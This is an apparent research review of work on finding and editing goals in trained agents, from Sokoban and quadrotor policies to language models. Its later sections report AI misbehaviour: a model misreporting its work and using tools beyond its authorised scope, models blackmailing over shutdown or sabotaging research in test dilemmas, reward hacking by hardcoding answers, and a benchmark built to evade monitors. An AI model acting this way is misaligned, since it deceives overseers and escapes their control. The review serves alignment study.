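Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such plans look like. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would ever push a box off it and in which direction. They did the same for the agent's own steps. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they formed paths that joined boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a promising route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues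 made the agent stand still for five moves before playing, its plans improved.

They also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. Edits to the agent's own route made it take the long way and solve the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random edits of the same size worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for a box's route. The probe-based edits changed the plan but not the goal, since the boxes ended up on targets whichever route the agent took.

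Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning to individual weights. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, activity on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Some weights extend each path by about one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, and where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by about 58%, compared with about 10% for the other 37.

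Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this agent is a real mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network with its own internal search and objective. That supports Wentworth's assumption that training can produce a search process. But Taufeeque and colleagues' account of why the agent prefers short routes is less encouraging for anyone who wants to edit its goals. Training penalised the agent 0.1 for every step, but the activations that represent a path don't depend on its length. The agent favours short routes because the two ends of a short path meet sooner during the search. An engineer who wanted to remove this preference would therefore find no stored value to overwrite. The same problem applies to the second warehouse robot, whose routes all bend towards keys.

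The planner seems to take its destination from a separate part of the network. A group of eight channels mostly marks the positions of the targets, along with some boxes and the agent, and the backward paths start from the targets. An editor might be able to write a false target there, as Mini and colleagues wrote a false piece of cheese. But in Sokoban the agent has nothing to do except put boxes on targets, and the Craftax study judged retargeting infeasible there for this or a similar reason. The successful edits changed things other than the agent's goal. Taufeeque and colleagues extended its competence by multiplying the path-lengthening weights by 1.4, after which it solved a 40×40 level despite having trained only on 10×10 boards.

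### Robots that already take goals

Robots often have a goal input built by their designers, which none of the game-playing agents had. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) worked with a trained policy that flies eight small quadrotors to assigned positions. They left its weights unchanged and trained a classifier to flag activations that tend to come shortly before a crash. A second network then replaced the flagged activations with a prediction of what they would be even closer to the crash, so the policy reacted to danger earlier. Across 2,600 set-ups in which the unedited robots had crashed at least once, total collisions fell by nearly 90%, and the robots still completed their tasks. The edit makes danger appear nearer to the policy, much as the maze edits made cheese appear or disappear, but doesn't change the destinations.

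The group's next paper, *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), is more ambitious. Das and colleagues took a layer with 30 activations and trained a sparse autoencoder on it, which re-expresses the activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the features most closely related to a wanted behaviour. Then they trained a small steering network, by reward, to adjust each of those features at every step according to

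new value = m × old value + c,

where the steering network chooses m and c from the robot's current situation. The original policy stayed frozen throughout. They tried three behaviours in simulation, averaging each over 1,000 set-ups.

| Added behaviour | Measure of failure | Without editing | With editing | Robots that reached their goals safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set speed profile | Speed error, m/s | 0.322 | 0.085 | 88.8% → 89.9% |
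| Fly in a square formation | Deviation from the square | 0.280 | 0.086 | 99.7% → 99.4% |
| Keep out of sight of cameras | Camera sightings per flight | 3,597 | 1,151 | 92.4% → 91.2% |

The robots kept nearly all their flying skill. For the formation task, Das and colleagues also retrained the original policy on the same reward. Retraining left a larger formation error than the edit did, 0.199, and reduced the share of robots reaching their goals safely to 89%. When the steering network could alter all 30 activations, without picking features first, only 13% arrived safely. A careful edit can therefore do less damage than retraining, which is encouraging for goal editing in general. Das and colleagues also ran the formation edit on four real quadrotors.

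The camera result looks most like a new goal, because the original policy never trained with cameras and has no input for them. In simulations where cameras covered most of the room, some edited robots stopped short of their destinations to stay out of view. But the goal of avoiding cameras belongs to the steering network, which had its own reward and received the cameras' locations. Das and colleagues added a second agent that controls the first from inside, rather than finding the first agent's goal and changing it. Like copying weights in Craftax, their method needs a reward for whatever new behaviour the engineers want.

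### Looking for directions instead of neurons

Some searches for a goal may fail because they examine the wrong units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tests whether two functions can be separate even when every neuron serves both. Suppose one function reads the sum of two neurons' activations and another reads the difference. If the activations are 4 and 2, the first function reads 6 and the second reads 2. Silencing the first neuron changes the activations to 0 and 2, so the functions wrongly read 2 and −2. Changing the activations to 1 and −1 instead sets the sum to 0 but keeps the difference at 2, so only the first function breaks. The two functions can therefore be separated by changing a combination of neurons, but not by silencing either neuron alone.

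Saha and colleagues looked for such directions in recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They chose two tasks with no computation in common, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored each way of dividing up the network by how far removing one part harmed the first task and spared the second, and removing another part did the reverse. In networks with tanh neurons, a smooth type, dividing up individual neurons scored 0.00. Allowing rotated directions raised the score to 0.37, and allowing any well-behaved linear mixture raised it to 0.47.

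This supports Wentworth's complaint that researchers assume neurons are a network's natural units, and it gives an editor a reason to keep looking when no single neuron or channel represents a goal. But the result concerns functions, not goals, and competing tasks that share no computation are an easy case. A robot's liking for keys and its skill at reaching shelves both depend on driving, so they may overlap much more. Saha and colleagues also needed to know both tasks in advance and have correct answers for each to find the directions. An engineer who doesn't know that the robot likes keys would have no reason to look for a direction that separates keys from shelves.

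### The experiment still missing

The studies differ in the kind of agent they started with as much as in what they did to it.

| Agent | Goal input in training | What the researchers edited | New goals reached | Competence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, Mini and colleagues | None built in, though the picture shows the cheese | One activation, or one in each of 11 channels | Other places in the maze, mostly near the usual path | Still navigates, less reliably far from the path |
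| Heist, Cape Town thesis | None built in | One number added across a layer | Objects it had learned to collect | Mostly, except at the largest shifts |
| Craftax, activations | None | Directions found by probes | None | No successful edit to judge |
| Craftax, weights | None | 500 to 50,000 of 5 million weights | 12 objectives within its existing repertoire | Matched the retrained copies on the new reward |
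| Blue and purple keys | None | No edit reported | None reported | No edit to judge |
| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues | None built in, though the board shows the targets | Activations that represent planned routes | None, only other routes | Still solved 56% to 99% of levels by the chosen route |
| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues | None built in, though the board shows the targets | Path activations and path-lengthening weights | None, only other moves and a larger board | Solved a 40×40 level |
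| Quadrotors, 2025 | Yes, a position for each robot | Activations that precede crashes | None, only fewer crashes | Yes |
| Quadrotors, 2026 | Yes, a position for each robot | Selected features, through a second trained network | Extra aims added by the second network | Nearly all |

None of these studies took an agent that pursues new goals on request, showed that it also had an unwanted preference, edited that preference out, and then checked that the agent still pursued new goals. Only the quadrotors had a goal input, and Das and colleagues added aims to them without removing any. The maze agent had a well-documented unwanted preference but no goal input that a tester could vary before and after the edit. There is therefore no direct measurement of whether agents that are easy to retask are also easier to edit.

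Such an experiment could be built on existing agents. Meta Motivo and Chen's robot arms both take goals as input and have known tendencies that persist when the goal changes. Researchers could train several versions of one agent that differ in how varied their training goals were, give each the same unwanted liking for keys, and try the same edits on all of them. They would score each edit on how much it reduced detours in layouts where reaching the key conflicts with reaching the shelf, and on how many unfamiliar shelves the agent could still reach. If the edits scored better on the versions trained on more varied goals, that would be the first direct evidence that success at retasking predicts success at goal editing.

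## Instructions and trained dispositions in language-model agents

Agents built on language models come closest to meeting the conditions for that experiment. With its weights fixed, the same agent can make a competent attempt at finding a conference venue and then at tracing a bug in a payroll program. No other systems in use take on such a wide range of goals. Developers also work hard to change how these agents behave across all tasks, and some have published the results.

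### What the prompt sets and what training sets

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. It becomes an agent when a program uses its output to operate tools, such as a web browser, and adds the results to the text. The agent's goal input is part of that text. Whoever deploys the agent writes a system prompt with its standing instructions, and users then type their requests.

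The warehouse robot computes π_θ(a | s, g), with s and g as separate inputs. A language-model agent computes π_θ(a | x), where x is one long text that mixes instructions with emails, files and error messages. Markers in the text show who wrote which part, but the model must still infer from the wording what to do. This makes the goal input very flexible. For example, an owner can write "do what the clerks intend", which no z can express for Meta Motivo. But text that nobody meant as an instruction can also act as one, as when Gopher's ten worked examples led it to generate a needless question.

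Training determines the behaviour that instructions leave unspecified. Developers first pretrain the network to predict a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it on example conversations and apply reinforcement learning, using scores from people, other models or automatic checks. These later stages give the model dispositions that users don't have to specify, such as refusing certain requests or asking before deleting a file. Some developers describe the dispositions they want in a document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and states that it plays a crucial role in training.

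### A useless key on a text grid

The warehouse robot's bias toward keys has a real counterpart in a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grids to a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, one token per cell, and the model chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from open floors to full mazes. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, and an attempt failed if it took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

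The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only 67% of its moves in full mazes were optimal. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, whereas a habit like the coin-runner's tendency to move right would have produced one.

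Next they built grids where a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key to open it. In others, they kept the key but removed the door, so the key was useless. They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, and paired each grid with a matching one that had no key.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
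| Key needed for a locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Same two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs with no door to open. It rarely made a wrong move in those grids, but 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. That figure is hard to judge alone, because a random wrong move would often bring the model nearer the key too.

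The two-route grids are a better test because collecting the key there took no extra steps, so even a preference too weak to cause a detour could affect which route the model took. The model took the key in 67% of runs, compared with an expected 50% if it had no preference and always finished one route or the other. It may have favoured that route for another reason, such as the direction in which it set off. Its success rate was about four points lower with the key than without it, but with 100 pairs of runs, that gap could easily be chance.

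Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicts with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the agent works like the robot's scoring formula, in which the order determines the shelf and the weights add something for keys. But the system prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors. The model might reasonably have inferred from this that keys matter, so some of the pull toward keys could come from the goal input itself.

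### Reading the goal's location and the plan

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations just before it began to reason, to classify each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe never did better than 39%. The probes labelled the true goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, but they also labelled many nearby squares as the goal. On the 15×15 grids, only 7% of the squares labelled as the goal were the goal. The probe's best single guess of the goal's location was still less than two squares off on average, so the model seems to represent roughly where it has to go.

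That blur accounts for many of the model's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map that the probes recovered. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. A tester who saw only the wrong moves might have concluded that the model wasn't pursuing the goal.

They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't build a plan from its own earlier guesses. Using activations from before the model reasoned, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would score 25% and 0.1%. After the model had reasoned, the decoder got the first move right 66.5% of the time but did worse than before on sequences of five or more moves. The accuracy of the recovered map also fell from 75%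 to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding the next step.

The goal's location was much easier to read from the model's activations than to change. In a preliminary test, copying in activations from a run where the goal or the agent was in a different place changed the model's moves only when every layer was copied at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. In Mini and colleagues' maze network, by contrast, changing a single activation was often enough to send the agent somewhere new.

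The probe results concern the goal in the prompt. The probes had labels for walls and goals but none for keys, so they didn't show where the pull towards keys comes from.

### A model that finished its tasks and went past them

A far more capable agent had trouble staying within the limits of its tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.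 In a statement carried by IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), Jain described the second problem as one of "staying within scope and authorisation".

The equivalent in the warehouse would be a robot that reaches shelf 41 sooner by driving through a staff-only door, then reports that it took the aisle. A test that counted arrivals would rate it above the robot it replaced. The problem also counts against the hope that an agent's only motivation is to obey its goal input, because GPT-6.1 Astra pursued what users asked for but did not reliably respect the limits that came with the request.

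According to OpenAI, the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The model that followed Astra was better at its work but respected limits less than Astra did.

The cause is unknown, but training that rewards an agent for finishing long tasks without help might also teach it that stopping to ask is a waste of time. The skill and the overreach would then come from the same training, and might be hard to separate by editing the agent's goals. OpenAI does not rely on trained dispositions alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also covers sandboxing, monitoring and safeguards that block actions, which limit what an agent can do regardless of its dispositions.

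### Retraining a disposition

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an attempt by Anthropic researchers to change a disposition. They worked with fictional dilemmas that had exposed bad behaviour in models from several companies. In one, the system prompt gives the model a goal, such as serving American interests. The model then reads emails showing that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. The other dilemmas tempted the model to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

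The models in these tests pursued the goals they were given, but by means that their developers wanted them to reject. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that earlier safety training had consisted mostly of chats without tools, so it hadn't taught Claude how to behave as an agent. They also concluded that in the dilemmas, Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. As evidence, they reported that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the sabotage test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

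The effect of the name makes it harder to define a learned motivation as a tendency that persists whatever the goal input is. The robot was drawn to keys whatever it was ordered to do, but Claude behaved less well when it played a character with another name. Training seems to have attached some dispositions to a character, and the prompt helps determine which character the model plays.

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude invent tens of thousands of dilemmas much like the test, then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They got a larger effect by changing how they produced the answers. They added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be honest or to defer to human judgement, and had the model respond. Then they deleted those instructions and trained on what remained. In symbols, if x is the original prompt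 and x⁺ is the prompt with the extra instructions, training looks for new weights θ′ such that

π_θ′(a | x) ≈ π_θ(a | x⁺).

An agent that can behave well on request can produce its own training examples, and training on them teaches it to do unprompted what it had previously done only when told. Retasking can therefore help change an agent's dispositions. This method doesn't require knowing where the disposition is stored, but it does require ordinary retraining, with no guarantee about what else changes.

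| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour, averaged over three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with refusals | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with refusals and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind, but more of it | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

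The advice chats look quite unlike the test, because the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. Their effect also depended on careful editing. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

The two approaches differed most on tests that resembled neither kind of training. In a broader automated audit, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice chats did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Similarly, an engineer who penalised the robot for taking keys only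 when it was in aisle 6, and then tested it only there, would not find out whether it still took keys in other aisles.

The researchers also trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, none of them specifically about blackmail. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Further training can weaken dispositions from earlier training, but in a test on smaller models, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

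A clean audit is still limited evidence. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Other researchers at Anthropic have built a benchmark of misbehaviour designed to evade leading monitoring systems. A disposition that nobody suspects is even harder to find, because the tests may not include a situation that triggers it.

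### Steering a model away from cheating

Retraining changes the weights without showing what in them produced the behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) edited activations instead of retraining. They aimed to reduce reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that its designers didn't intend. Their model, Qwen3.5-27B, had to write code that passed tests containing deliberate errors, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by hardcoding the expected answers. The model cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted ones.

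Adding principles against cheating to the prompt cut the cheating rate to 2%. Meek and colleagues doubt that this would hold up in long tasks, where the model may lose sight of early instructions, and found that hostile prompting can undo much of the gain. Safeguards in the prompt also fail when someone leaves them out, as when the clerk forgets to tell the robot to leave the keys alone.

They then looked for a direction in the activations that separated sentences where the model set out to cheat from sentences where it explicitly declined. When they translated this direction back into words, the nearest ones included "trick" and "disguise". Let v be the direction, with length 1, h the activations at one layer, and p = v · h how far the activations lie along it. One of their edits, called capping, replaces h with

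h − max(0, p − τ) v,

where τ is a threshold. If τ is 2 and p is 5, the edit pulls p back to 2. If p is 1, nothing changes. Adding a fixed vector would shift the activations in both cases, so capping disturbs the model less.

Capping cut cheating to 3% or less without significantly reducing ordinary problem-solving. The best result came from a different vector, which the researchers had adjusted until it made the model more likely to write sentences declining to cheat. Adding it at every step of the model's reasoning reduced cheating to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original problems.

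The effect also spread beyond code. Vectors from the coding tasks greatly reduced cheating on 309 non-coding written tasks, although Meek and colleagues had to reset the thresholds and also trained some new vectors. Steering the model towards cheating while it wrote short stories made the main character lie more often, and steering it away from cheating made lies rarer, though by less. Editing this direction therefore changes more than the model's attitude to coding tests.

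Of all these studies, this comes closest to the missing experiment. Meek and colleagues weakened an unwanted tendency in an agent that takes instructions, then checked that it could still solve ordinary coding problems. They did not check that it could still pursue a wide range of new goals. They also knew which tendency to look for and had labelled examples of it. They studied one model and used another to label its behaviour.

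It is also unclear whether the edit changed the model's goal. Subtracting the cheese vector made the maze agent behave as though there were no cheese. Steering might similarly keep the model from thinking of ways to cheat without changing how strongly it is motivated to pass the test. A devaluation test might help distinguish these possibilities, but in either case the tendency to cheat would probably return as soon as the steering stopped.

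### Whether a pointer would be enough

Language models may pick up goals of almost every kind from their training text, as the Craftax work suggests, and this is one reason for optimism about editing their goals. A model that has read about loyal assistants and careful engineers already has some concept of what such people pursue, so changing its goal might only require pointing it to the right concept. If a network already distinguished a million goals, picking one would take about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Building "what the clerks intend" from nothing would take far more.

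On this argument, retasking is relevant evidence after all, because an agent that can act on a request to do what the clerks intend must represent that goal well enough to pursue it. This makes the concept half of Wentworth's plan more plausible for language models than for Meta Motivo. Retasking gives much less support to the other half, a planner that would accept the concept as its lasting goal.

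Some experiments fit the idea of a pointer. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, after pretraining but before fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their documents discussed different specifications. This suggests that fine-tuning didn't build values from the examples alone, and that the documents changed which values the examples pointed to.

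It is also easier to explain how three million tokens of advice chats changed Claude's behaviour if the chats brought out something the model already knew. Kutasov and colleagues had hoped that training on a few of Claude's traits would bring out the whole character, as they say happened in an earlier experiment on auditing models. They also found that models with better recall of the constitution tended to behave better in the blackmail test. But these models had trained on different amounts of material, and more training could have improved both recall and behaviour.

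OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. A model trained on documents about misaligned AIs became less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Documents about aligned AIs and documents about misaligned ones led to similar scores on realistic chat and agent tests. The researchers present these as early negative results and remain hopeful about other versions of the method. The two companies' experiments differed in their models, documents and later training, and nobody has shown which difference explains the results.

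A pointer could also bring in more than anyone intended. The text from which a model learns what a helpful AI is like also includes stories about AIs that turn on people, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute part of Claude's misbehaviour to such stories. If Arghal and colleagues are right about the keys, GPT-OSS-20B learned that keys are worth picking up from the same text that taught it what a goal square is.

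A model can know a set of values without holding them. Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on the constitution what Claude thinks about various questions, and then what they themselves think. The two sets of answers differed, even for Claude Opus 4.5.
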